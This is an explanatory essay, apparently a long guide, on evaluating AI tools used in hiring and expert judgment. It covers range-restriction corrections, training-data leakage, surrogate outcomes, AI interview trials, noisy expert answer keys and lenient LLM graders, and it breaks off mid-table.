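Sackett, Berry and colleagues accept in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a reply to Oh, Le and Roth, that some concurrent studies are heavily restricted, but they doubt that such studies are common. Kulikowski thinks they may be common, because employers have long valued mental ability and may well have tested for it when they hired the people in these studies.

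Better records could settle this. Oh and colleagues call for large public collections of applicant data. Sackett and colleagues suggest that an employer running a concurrent study, which tests current employees, should also give the test to current applicants without using their scores in hiring. The employer could then directly measure how the spread of scores differs between the two groups.

### What to do when the data are missing

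Even researchers who agreed on the likely amount of restriction could disagree about what to publish when a study doesn't report it. Sackett and colleagues follow a principle of conservative estimation. Without a credible U ratio, they make no correction and say that the result is probably a little low.

Oh and colleagues object that the rule is close to a ban, because it requires the spread of applicants' scores, which concurrent studies by their nature don't have. They would start from national figures for applicants and reduce the standard deviation by about 10%, a figure calculated in 1994, because applicants for a particular job vary less. But Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute some of the overcorrection for mental ability tests to using national norms instead of the recent spread in local applicant pools. A fixed reduction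 from 1994 may therefore not suit the people applying today.

Ones and Viswesvaran argue that a deliberately conservative estimate is biased, and that researchers should aim for accuracy. An estimate that is too low can do harm, because an employer that relies on it might give up a useful test. Inflated estimates can do harm too. Sackett and colleagues calculated the combined validity of six selection methods. Dropping the mental ability test lowers it from .66 to .46 with the older validity figures, but only from .61 to .56 with the revised ones. Of the methods they compared, mental ability tests also had the largest average score gap between Black and white people, so many employers would accept a small loss of validity to avoid using one. An employer that relied on an inflated estimate might keep turning away Black applicants for very little benefit.

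Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, focus on the ranking of methods. If researchers correct only some methods for restriction, a difference between two methods may come from the correction rather than the methods themselves. In the 2022 estimates, for example, integrity tests and mental ability tests tie at .31, but only the integrity figure is corrected for restriction. Without that correction, it would be about .25.

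Sackett and colleagues treated the two results differently because the integrity studies they used had tested applicants and a credible U ratio was available. Each choice is defensible by itself, but a reader can't safely rank the results against each other.

Bobko and colleagues propose "considered estimation" instead. Researchers would correct every method for restriction in the same way and report how the results change under different assumptions. They would also separate what a method measures from how it measures it, since an interview can test mental ability, social skill or both. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that "conservative estimation" only ever referred to a narrow rule about corrections, and that most of these complaints concern other choices.

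In 2022, Sackett and colleagues had already recalculated their estimates using a lower rating reliability of .52 and the most range restriction they considered plausible on average. The estimate for mental ability tests rose from .31 to .36, and the estimate for structured interviews rose from .42 to .48. However, they applied the same degree of restriction to every method, so the recalculation doesn't address the claim that restriction is greater for mental ability tests than for other methods.

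The dispute continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) brought together critics from several of these exchanges to affirm the evidence for using such tests in hiring and admissions. On the evidence so far, Hunter's U ratio of 1.5 was too high, and .51 is very hard to defend as a general figure for today's jobs. It is less clear how far above .22 the true average lies. When the amount of restriction is unknown, publishing results for several plausible amounts is more useful than arguing for one.

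### Why an average can't vouch for one tool

The range of validity for structured interviews matters more to most employers than the drop in the average from .51 to .42. If validity follows a bell curve across settings, one structured interview in ten has a validity below .18 and one in ten has a validity above .66. This range estimates real differences between settings, after allowing for chance. More studies could therefore make the estimate more precise without narrowing the range, whereas a confidence interval narrows as researchers collect more data.

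Background questionnaires have a slightly lower average validity than structured interviews, .38 compared with .42, but their validity varies much less. If an employer picked one of each at random, the interview would be the better predictor only about 58 times in 100. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might therefore compare the low ends of the ranges, which are .26 for questionnaires and .18 for interviews.

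Sackett and colleagues give several reasons for such variation. One label can cover very different tools, and some employers build theirs with more care than others. Assessment centres, for example, predicted performance better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers than when they included only one of these groups. Jobs also differ, as does what supervisors count as good performance.

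Differences in what supervisors rate can reverse a comparison between two methods. In separate meta-analyses, mental ability tests had an average validity of .51 and assessment centres .37. In studies where the same people took both and the same ratings were used to check both, mental ability tests had .22 and assessment centres .44. The ratings in the mental ability research were almost entirely about tasks, while those in the assessment centre research were much broader.

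Sackett and colleagues treat a meta-analysis as a "road map" to methods that are likely to be useful, rather than as a prediction of a method's exact validity in a particular workplace.

### What to ask of a claim about an AI

An AI vendor can make the same mistakes, and a buyer who sees only the final number has no way of finding them. The remedy is to publish the raw correlation, every correction with the source of its figures, and the result without each correction. For the invented employer, that would take four lines:

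| Corrections made | Source of the figures | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 recruits, each rated by one supervisor after a year | .20 |
| Unreliable ratings only | Reliability of .60, from published research on direct supervisors | .26 |
| Range restriction only | U ratio of 1.25, from the employer's own applicants and recruits | .25 |
| Both | As above | .32 |

Readers who distrust the borrowed reliability estimate can use .25, and those who doubt that the conditions for Case II hold can use .26. If only .32 were reported, neither group could calculate a figure they accept.

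A less careful vendor might use the older reliability estimate of .52 and infer a U ratio of 2.14 because the employer hired one applicant in five. Each number has a published precedent, but together they raise the same .20 to .53, which is higher than the 1998 figure for mental ability tests, even though the AI is no better than before.

The vendor should also say, for each client, whether the scores influenced hiring. Suppose two clients used the AI's scores to hire and eight tested the AI on existing staff. Applying a U ratio from the first two to all ten would repeat the error that Sackett and colleagues found in the research on hiring tests. But the other eight may need their own U ratios, which the vendor can get by running the AI on those clients' old applications. Oh and colleagues expect validation studies of newer tools, including automated scoring of essays and video interviews,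 to involve more range restriction than Sackett and colleagues assume.

Buyers need the results for each client as well as the average. Tools called "AI video interviews" probably vary at least as much as structured interviews do, and in 2023 Sackett and colleagues did not yet have enough validity studies of AI-based methods to compare them with older ones. If a vendor lists each client's job type, sample size, outcome measure and model version beside the raw correlation, a buyer can look for the workplaces most like its own and see the tool's worst results.

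## Judging decisions before their outcomes arrive

While the hypothetical employer waits a year for its ratings, the model, the job and the way people apply may all change. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* that applicants increasingly draft their résumés with language models, which may make the résumés more alike. An AI that could tell good applications from bad ones last year may be worse at it this year.

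When the ratings arrive, the employer can still use them to check whether the vendor's original claims were right and to build test cases for the next version. Both uses depend on records that the employer has to start keeping before the AI scores anyone.

### What to freeze and what to keep

The employer should use one version of the AI for the whole hiring round, with the same instructions, settings and cut-off. If the vendor changes the model halfway through, the final correlation will describe a mixture of two products. A vendor that won't hold the model still can at least label each score with the version that produced it. The employer also needs to keep:

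- every application exactly as it arrived, including those of the 800 people it rejected (privacy law may limit for how long)
- the AI's score for each applicant, saved before anyone made a decision
- the recruiter's decision and reasons, and whether the recruiter had seen the score
- the rating form and the duties of the job at the time, because a new form can change the ratings as much as a new AI can change the scores

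When a new version comes out, the employer can run it on last year's applications. Suppose the new scores correlate .95 with the old ones. If both follow bell curves, about 35 of the 200 highest-scoring applicants would be different people. The new version's validity could differ too. If the old scores correlated .20 with the ratings, the new scores' correlation could mathematically be anywhere from −.12 to .50. It would probably be close to .20, but the employer can calculate it from last year's ratings.

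### Four ways to get an answer

| Option | Time needed | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | A year or more | The version that scored the applicants | That version may no longer be in use |
| Score current staff | Weeks | Whether scores match the ratings of people who stayed | Leavers and rejected applicants are missing |
| Test on past cases | Days | Whether the AI can predict results the employer already has | The AI may have seen the results |
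| Use surrogate outcomes | A month or more | Early results that should track the later one | An early gain may not last |

Waiting for outcomes requires the fewest assumptions, but the AI may score another 1,000 applicants before the employer learns how well it scored the first 1,000. The other options are most useful as evidence while the employer waits.

Scoring current staff is quick because their ratings already exist. The main problems are that earlier selection can narrow the range of scores and that the worst recruits may have left. If staff fill out new applications for the study, those applications will include experience gained in the job, which real applicants don't have. Their original applications are a better test, but using them makes the study a test on past cases.

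### When the AI may already have the answer

Some of the text a language model learns from was written after the decisions an evaluator wants to test it on. Suppose the employer tests a 2026 model on people it hired in 2022. Their ratings are private, but a public career profile may show that one of them became a team leader in 2024. If the model was trained on that profile, a high score may reflect memory instead of judgment. An AI with web access could look the person up. The file can also reveal the outcome, for example if someone in the personnel office added a note after the person was hired.

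This can happen even when the model doesn't recognise anyone. A model assessing restaurants' loan applications from 2019 may mark them all down because its training data covers the lockdowns of 2020, which no loan officer could have known about at the time. Removing the applicants' names would not help.

An evaluator can look for leaked answers in several ways:

1. Give the model only each person's name and the date of the application. If its scores still predict the outcome, it is using something other than the application (possibly prejudices about names, which would be a separate problem).
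2. Change the names, employers and other identifying details, then score the applications again. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the model had recognised people.
3. Compare cases whose outcomes came before the end of the model's training data with cases whose outcomes came later.

Only the last of the three checks can detect the lockdown problem, but it needs a comparison, because the later cases may be harder. Suppose the AI judges 80% of the earlier cases correctly and 60% of the later ones. An older model, whose training data ended before any of these outcomes, gets 63% and 60%. The older model's 3-point drop suggests that the later cases are slightly harder, and leaked answers are a likely explanation for the other 17 points of the AI's drop.

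The evaluator should block web access during the test and ask the vendor when the newest training data of any kind was collected, since developers often add material after the main training. These checks can miss a small leak, but saving the AI's scores for today's applicants and waiting for their results avoids the problem altogether.

### Forecasting a late result from early ones

A surrogate outcome is an early result that an evaluator uses in place of a later one. Companies often use surrogates when they test changes to their products. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the simplest version, which assumes that the long-run effect on a measure equals the short-run effect, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, an employer might assume that an AI that raised one-month retention by 10% would also raise two-year retention by 10%.

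Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early results into a single forecast, called a surrogate index. For the employer, it would work like this:

1. Using past employees, work out how their results after two years depended on their early results and on what the employer knew when it hired them.
2. Randomly choose which vacancies to fill with the AI's help and which to fill without it.
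3. Use the relationship from the first step to predict each new recruit's two-year result from their early results.
4. Compare the average prediction for the two groups of vacancies.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions. The two groups in the trial must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. New recruits must turn out like past employees who had the same background and early results. Finally, the decision must affect the late result only through the early ones, so once an evaluator knows someone's background and early results, learning that the AI helped choose that person should not change the forecast.

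The last condition can easily fail. Suppose the employer wants recruits who are still there and doing well after two years, and it uses a training test in the first month as its early measure. Among past employees, 70% of those who passed the test met the two-year goal, compared with 30% of those who failed. The employer fills 100 vacancies with the AI's help, and 80 of those recruits pass. It fills another 100 without the AI, and 60 pass.

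- Forecast with the AI: (80 × .70) + (20 × .30) = 62 successes
- Forecast without the AI: (60 × .70) + (40 × .30) = 54 successes

The index predicts that the AI will produce eight more successes. But suppose the AI favours quick learners who soon get bored, so only 55% of its recruits who passed the test meet the two-year goal. The AI then produces (80 × .55) + (20 × .30) = 50 successes, four fewer than without it. Statisticians call an early gain that goes with a later loss the surrogate paradox.

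A survey at three months might have revealed the boredom. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that the condition becomes easier to defend as evaluators add more early results. It also points out that even if the early results carry the decision's whole effect, an unmeasured factor may influence both the early and the late results. Motivated employees, for example, may be more likely both to pass the test and to stay. If the vendor coaches recruits for the test, more will pass without being more motivated, and the index will overstate the benefit.

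An evaluator can check an index once the late results arrive. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice, so the method of combining the early results mattered. An employer would need to repeat this check with its own staff, because an index that works for revenue may not work for job performance.

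### A hiring experiment with 70,000 applicants

The largest trial of AI in job interviews also had to rely mainly on early results. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or a voice AI. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive.

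A recruitment firm in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs between March and June 2025 (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, August version). It randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and the AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI. Applicants also took a language and reasoning test.

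| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

These figures include the about 5% of the AI's interviews that ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and the 7% that had technical problems.

The retention figures count everyone who applied, so they rise when more people start work. Among those who started, about 82% in both groups were still there a month later, so the AI interviews led to more hires who were about as likely to stay. That is a good result for a firm that struggles to fill vacancies, because lowering the standard to make more offers could easily have brought in people who left sooner.

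Tinbergen Institute's *AI Automation of Job Interviews* (2025), an abstract for a talk on the study, reports that retention was 16% to 18% higher among all applicants over periods of up to four months, so the one-month result was a good guide to the next three. Four months is still a short time to judge a worker, even in an industry where as many as 60% may leave each year.

The evidence on productivity is narrower. Zhao and Wei report that the 2026 version found no statistically significant or economically meaningful difference, but that records covered only some workers, and the workers covered varied by measure. The finding gives some reassurance that the quality of work didn't drop sharply, but it doesn't compare everyone hired through the two kinds of interview.

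It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI's questions. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the benefit to interviews that were more consistent but still responsive to each applicant. In the 2025 data, half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But the economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, note that the AI could interview people almost immediately, while human interviews had to be scheduled. Some applicants may have lost interest while they waited. Benzell and Fradkin also point out that retention would not reveal a few disastrous recruits, or a few outstanding people the AI interviews had missed.

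The biggest limitation for the invented employer is that this AI collected information while humans made the decisions. The trial is good evidence for letting an AI conduct structured interviews for jobs like these, but it did not test whether employers could pick the right people using an AI's own scores. Jabarian, who became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study ended, suggests in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

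The trial also showed that expert opinion can be an unreliable substitute for outcomes. When the firm surveyed its recruiters, 48% expected AI interviews to lower retention and only 13% expected them to raise it.

### Passing an interview is a weaker outcome

Aka and colleagues ran two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the four researchers are affiliated. In the first, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw either the AI's report as well as the résumé, or only the résumé and an automated résumé score. Hiring managers who didn't know which recruiters had shortlisted an applicant then held the final interviews. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

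The second experiment made the AI interview part of the application process for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher with the AI interview, but few people reached the final round, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points.

The managers couldn't favour the AI's choices, but a final interview only predicts how someone will work. An AI interview may select people who are good at interviews, and they would do well in the final one whether or not they were better engineers.

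The researchers also checked LinkedIn after five months. In the second experiment's AI group, 41% of shortlisted applicants reported a new job, compared with 23% of those who passed the AI interview, 21% of those who failed it and 16% of those who never finished it. The small gap between passing and failing suggests that getting a new job is a weak measure of skill, and the researchers think that finishing the interview mainly reflects motivation to find work. Some shortlisted applicants may also have got the job they were shortlisted for, in which case their new jobs partly resulted from the decision being evaluated. The researchers had no data on retention or productivity after hiring.

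### A schedule for the employer

| Time after hiring | What the employer can conclude | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Whether applicants finish the process, recruits turn up and unusually many leave | How well they will work |
| One year | How closely that version's scores track the ratings | Whether a newer version does as well |
| Several years | Who stayed, earned promotion or lost the job for misconduct | How the AI would do in a different job |

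Serious problems with the process can show up in the first month. Aka and colleagues cite a trial in which requiring an AI-assessed interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and the requirement deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. A small improvement is much harder to detect. If the employer split 1,000 applicants evenly and got the same results as the firm in the Philippines, 27 people in one group and 23 in the other would still be employed after a month, a difference that chance could easily produce.

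After five yearly rounds of 200 recruits each, the confidence interval around a correlation of .20 would narrow to between .14 and .26. The employer should combine rounds only if it used the same version throughout, or if the versions gave similar results on the stored applications and ratings.

Some events should prompt a fresh evaluation before the next one is due:

- The vendor changes the model, its instructions or the information it can look up.
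- The employer advertises somewhere new, or the spread of applicants' scores shifts.
- The duties of the job or the rating form change.
- Recruiters begin to follow the scores more closely than they did during the last evaluation.
- An early result falls outside a range the employer set in advance. If 18% of recruits normally leave in the first month, about 36 of 200 will go in an ordinary round, and chance will rarely push the number above 47.

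Evaluators can use the stored applications and ratings for a quick first check after the model changes. They need new outcomes if the job itself changes, because the old ratings are for work that the recruits will no longer be doing.

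## Scoring an AI against experts who disagree

Some judgments cannot be checked against a later outcome. If an AI reports that a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, an evaluator will usually compare its answer with radiologists' readings of the same image. The hypothetical employer would be making a similar comparison if it asked managers to mark each application "qualified" or "not qualified" and tested whether an AI gave the same answers. The answer key in such tests is one expert's verdict or a majority vote, and either can be wrong.

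### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the key is wrong in a share *e*. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, the AI can match the key in two ways. Both are right in *a*(1 − *e*) of cases. Both are wrong in (1 − *a*)*e* of cases, and they still match, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Adding the two shares gives:

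observed accuracy = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

If the answer key is wrong in 15% of cases, a perfect judge scores 85%, which is the measurement ceiling. With two possible answers, an AI that is right 95% of the time scores 81.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. The key's errors shrink the gap between them from 5 points to 3.5, so an evaluator who tests both on the same cases needs about twice as many cases to detect it. With more than two possible answers, the AI and the key can both be wrong and still disagree, but the ceiling is still 1 − *e*, where *e* is the key's error rate.

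When an AI is accurate, even a few errors in the answer key can distort the results. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (Randall and Heisenberg, 2026) cites a calculation by Lam and Stork that if 1% of the key is wrong, a model with a true error rate of 6% appears to make 15% more errors than it does. The formula above gives the same result, an apparent error rate of 6.9%. The paper also cites Northcutt and colleagues, who estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the answers in ten popular image test sets were wrong, and reported that small numbers of such errors can lead developers to choose the wrong model.

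Errors in the answer key distort an AI's score more when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the key lists all 20 but also lists 10 healthy people by mistake. A perfect AI would agree with the key on 99% of patients, but it would appear to miss 10 of the 30 listed as sick.

An evaluator can estimate the experts' error rate, *e*, from how often two of them agree. If both are wrong at the same rate and for unrelated reasons, they agree in (1 − *e*)² + *e*² of cases, which is 74.5% when *e* is 15%. A perfect AI could still score 85% against either expert, and more against a majority vote of several such experts. An AI's score can therefore exceed the rate at which experts agree with each other, though people often treat that rate as the ceiling.

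### Scores above the ceiling

If an answer key is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, a perfect judge would match it 850 times. An AI that matches it 900 times must have repeated at least 50 of its errors. The evaluator may have overestimated the key's error rate, which is easy to do from a small sample. If not, the AI has probably learned the key's mistakes, which could happen if a vendor trained it on reports by the radiologist who wrote the key.

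An AI that scores below the ceiling may still match some of the key's mistakes. For example, it could match the key on 840 cases, including 100 where both are wrong.

In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) estimated the highest meaningful score on an answer key that records whether a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking or only paused. An AI labelled the recordings, and one person listened to 197 clips to check the labels. The labels were right 99.3% of the time where two other sources of evidence about the pause agreed with each other, and 93.5% of the time where they disagreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives a ceiling of 97.1%, which is a rough estimate because it relies on one listener and 197 clips. Santhoshkumar warns that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labeller's errors. The best model scored 86.1%. If its errors are unrelated to the key's, its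 true accuracy is about 88%, so mistakes in the key explain little of its shortfall.

### Where a majority vote goes wrong

Suppose five experts judge 1,000 cases, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Vote | Cases | Cases where the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 328 | Fewer than 1 |
| 4–1 | 416 | 6 |
| 3–2 | 256 | 51 |

The majority is right in 94% of cases overall, and nearly nine-tenths of its errors are in the cases that split three to two. Real cases vary in difficulty, so the disputed ones are likely to be harder than average, and the majority may be wrong in them even more often. If the majority were wrong in 40% of the disputed cases, a judge who is right 90% of the time would score 58% on them and one who is right 70% of the time would score 54%, so these cases would barely distinguish the two judges.

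*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays for which five radiologists had independently recorded whether each of several conditions was present. The majority vote counted as the correct answer. Three other radiologists and four AI models then answered the same questions. The other radiologists' average accuracy was .95 where the five agreed, but .63 where the five split three to two, which is only a little better than guessing at random.

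For medical devices visible on the X-ray, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were:

| Vote of the five | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | GPT-5.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 76% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 60% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The model was far behind on the images that the five experts found clear, but only 7 points behind on the disputed ones. A gap that small on 50 images could be due to chance.

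Elangovan and colleagues also used the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive findings that match the key with the share of the key's positive findings that the judge catches. On that measure, the average gap between people and models in disputed cases was close to zero. Gaps in accuracy generally shrank too but didn't disappear. The models' ranking also became unreliable. Google's Gemini 3 did better than the older Gemini 2.5 where the radiologists agreed, but appeared slightly worse where they disagreed.

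A single overall score can therefore make a weak model look as good as an expert. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's overall F1 score was .66 and the radiologists' was .68. On the images where the five agreed, the scores were .35 and .70. Only six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so this gap is less reliable than it looks. The result for medical devices is stronger evidence, since nearly half of the 345 clear images showed one.

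Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share that are positive. On yes-or-no questions, they advise against judging a model by its overall score alone if that score is below 80%.

The people who set the answer key should not also be the people the AI is compared with, because that would make human accuracy look higher than it is. When five radiologists agree, each of them matches the majority by definition, whereas the three outside that group matched it 95% of the time.

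### What goes missing with the disputed cases

Using only the clear cases may give the cleanest comparison, but it would have left almost no enlarged hearts to test the AI on. A majority of the five radiologists found 151 enlarged hearts in the 500 images, and all five agreed on only six of them. Most of the unanimous verdicts were that nothing was wrong.

Doctors are also most likely to want a second opinion on disputed cases. A test that leaves out unclear images can't show whether an AI that excels on clear ones makes reckless judgments on the rest.

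Randall and Heisenberg found a similar problem with flood maps. An annotator had drawn the edge of a flood inconsistently through a forest, so the researchers tried ignoring a wide band around the edge. The model's precision (the share of predicted flooding that was real) was then .945, close to the .908 they found with a corrected map. But the scores were close only because the band also covered nearly all of an area where the model had wrongly predicted flooding, so the test discarded that mistake along with the bad labels.

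An evaluator can keep the cases experts disagree on and report the AI's results on them separately. If better evidence is available, such as a biopsy or a later scan, the money for it is best spent on these cases.

### More experts, or a clearer question

Adding experts works well when there is one right answer and the experts make mistakes for unrelated reasons. If each expert is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of five 94%. The evaluator can ask two experts about every case and bring in a third only when they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same verdicts as asking three every time, and with experts who are right 80% of the time, only 32% of cases need the third.

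When a third expert settles a disagreement between two others, Elangovan and colleagues treat the verdict as one more opinion rather than the truth, because a different third expert might have sided with the other person.

Experts may also disagree because they are answering different questions. One manager may count a year in a shop as sales experience while another counts only selling to businesses. Santhoshkumar found an extreme case, in which a simple rule labelled a pause "unfinished" whenever it fell inside a transcript segment. A listener who heard those clips agreed with the label only 44.4% of the time. The listener was judging whether the sentence was complete, while the rule effectively recorded whether the speaker carried on, so adding more listeners would not have fixed the rule.

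Clearer instructions for raters can help as much as more raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, simulated choosing an AI grader, a language model that scores the output of other AI systems. When raters had an option for every view they might hold, such as "maybe", one human rating per item led to choices as good as three ratings per item without the full set of options.

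### Weighing experts by their records

A majority vote counts a careless expert as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each expert's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the majority answer to each case as provisionally true.
2. Calculate how often each expert says "ill" when the provisional answer is "ill", and how often each says "healthy" when it is "healthy".
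3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each patient is ill, giving more weight to experts with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method finds that one radiologist is right 95% of the time and two others 65% of the time, and that half of all patients are ill. If the two weaker radiologists say "ill" and the stronger one says "healthy", the majority vote is "ill". But the odds that the patient is ill are (.65/.35)² × (.05/.95), or about .18 to 1, so the probability that the patient is healthy is about 85%.

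This method suits large projects in which the same experts judge many overlapping cases and differ in skill. It assumes that their mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is taken into account. If two radiologists learned the same bad habit from the same teacher, the method will overestimate their skill because they often agree. It also assumes that each case has a true answer, so it is a poor choice when both sides of a dispute have a reasonable view.

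### Scoring against the spread of opinion

If three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, an evaluator can compare the AI's probability with 60% instead of treating "yes" as the correct answer. An estimate of 65% then scores better than one of 99%. This works well when the evidence itself is unclear and a doctor could act on a probability, for example by ordering another scan.

Five votes are a rough measure of what the profession thinks. If 60% of all radiologists would say "yes", there is about a one in three chance that the majority of a panel of five would say "no". The test must also include clear cases, because an AI that knew nothing about hearts would score quite well on the disputed ones by answering 50% every time.

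The same idea can improve AI graders. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging a grader's possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigned to each, consistently worked better than taking the most likely score.

### Allowing more than one answer

When five experts split three to two, each may be certain of their answer, and some are wrong, or all five may consider either answer reasonable and have picked one because they had to. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by asking each expert to mark every answer they would accept.

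Forcing raters to choose one answer can change which AI grader looks best. Suppose people rate 100 online comments as toxic or not. Sixty are clear, and for the other 40 the raters would accept either answer, but they say "not toxic" when they have to choose. Grader A is right on all 60 clear comments and calls the other 40 toxic. Grader B gets ten of the clear ones wrong and calls the other 40 not toxic. A scores 60% and B scores 90% against the forced choices, but A scores 100% and B still scores 90% when any answer the raters would accept counts as correct.

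Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea with real ratings of toxic comments. The data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 30%, the usual check picked a grader that would match people's decisions on 55% of comments, although another grader would have matched them on 84%. When they assumed 20% or less, the usual check picked the best grader. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often raters would also accept an answer they didn't choose, which most rating projects don't measure. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and finds that the usual approach can pick graders that perform as much as 31% worse.

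Accepting several answers is right for questions of taste or degree, such as whether a reply is helpful. It would be a mistake when only one answer can be correct, such as whether a patient has a fracture, because the AI would get credit for agreeing with a radiologist who was wrong.

### One accuracy figure can hide a lenient grader

An AI grader can agree with people most of the time and still miss most errors. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback.

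Suppose 80 of 100 pieces of feedback are correct, and a grader passes 96% of the correct ones and 75% of the wrong ones. It will pass about 92 pieces when only 80 are correct, which makes the system under test look much better than it is. Its verdicts will be right about 82% of the time, compared with 80% if it passed everything. Evaluators should therefore report a grader's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect work.

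If people have checked a sample, the evaluator can correct the pass rate:

true share correct = (pass rate − share of wrong answers passed) ÷ (share of correct answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

In the example this is (.918 − .75) ÷ (.96 − .75), or .80. Dividing by .21 multiplies any error in the pass rate by almost five, so the correction is sensitive to small errors when a grader is this lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a related correction, based on a small set of human judgments, sharply reduced the largest errors and worked better than combining several graders' votes. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents that the same grader can also give the same text different scores on different runs, across several text-generation tasks, so an evaluator should check more than one run.

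### When the AI is right and the key is wrong

The more accurate an AI is, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are really errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions. When the AI and the key disagree, the key is wrong about one time in six if the AI is right on 80% of the questions, and nearly three-quarters of the time if the AI is right on 98%.

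For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, as wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. Its final score was 49 out of 50. They also accepted more answers on two questions that had not fully specified which conventions to use.

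The earlier audit of physics tests by Ansari and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Of 308 apparent mistakes across six tests, experts attributed 194 to the question or the key, 95 to the grading and 19 to the AI. Some of the grading faults were trivial. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same value.

The flood-mapping example shows how a model can do better than its training data. Annotators mapping a 2023 flood in Italy had left out water hidden under cloud. A model trained partly on those maps still predicted flooding there from rainfall and terrain, but its predictions were scored as errors against the original map, giving a precision of .52. Randall and Heisenberg raised this to .80 by comparing large patches of land instead of single pixels. This method counts a whole patch as flooded if as little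 as 2.5% of it is, so some of the improvement may come from overlooking real mistakes.

### Rechecking without favouring the AI

An expert who knows that a famous model disagrees with the key may defer to the model, or may defend a colleague. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers examined the AI's responses along with the reference solutions, so a persuasive but wrong derivation could have swayed some of them. Blind adjudication reduces this risk:

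1. Choose experts who had no part in writing the key.
2. Ask them to answer the question themselves before they see anyone else's answer.
3. Show them the AI's answer and the key's in random order and the same format, without saying which is which.
4. Let them choose either answer, both or neither, or reject the question as unclear.
5. Include cases where the AI and the key agreed, so that a case's presence doesn't reveal a dispute.

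The last step also prevents a statistical bias. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the answer key is right on 850, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 765 (match) | 135 (marked wrong) |
| AI wrong | 85 (marked wrong) | 15 (match) |

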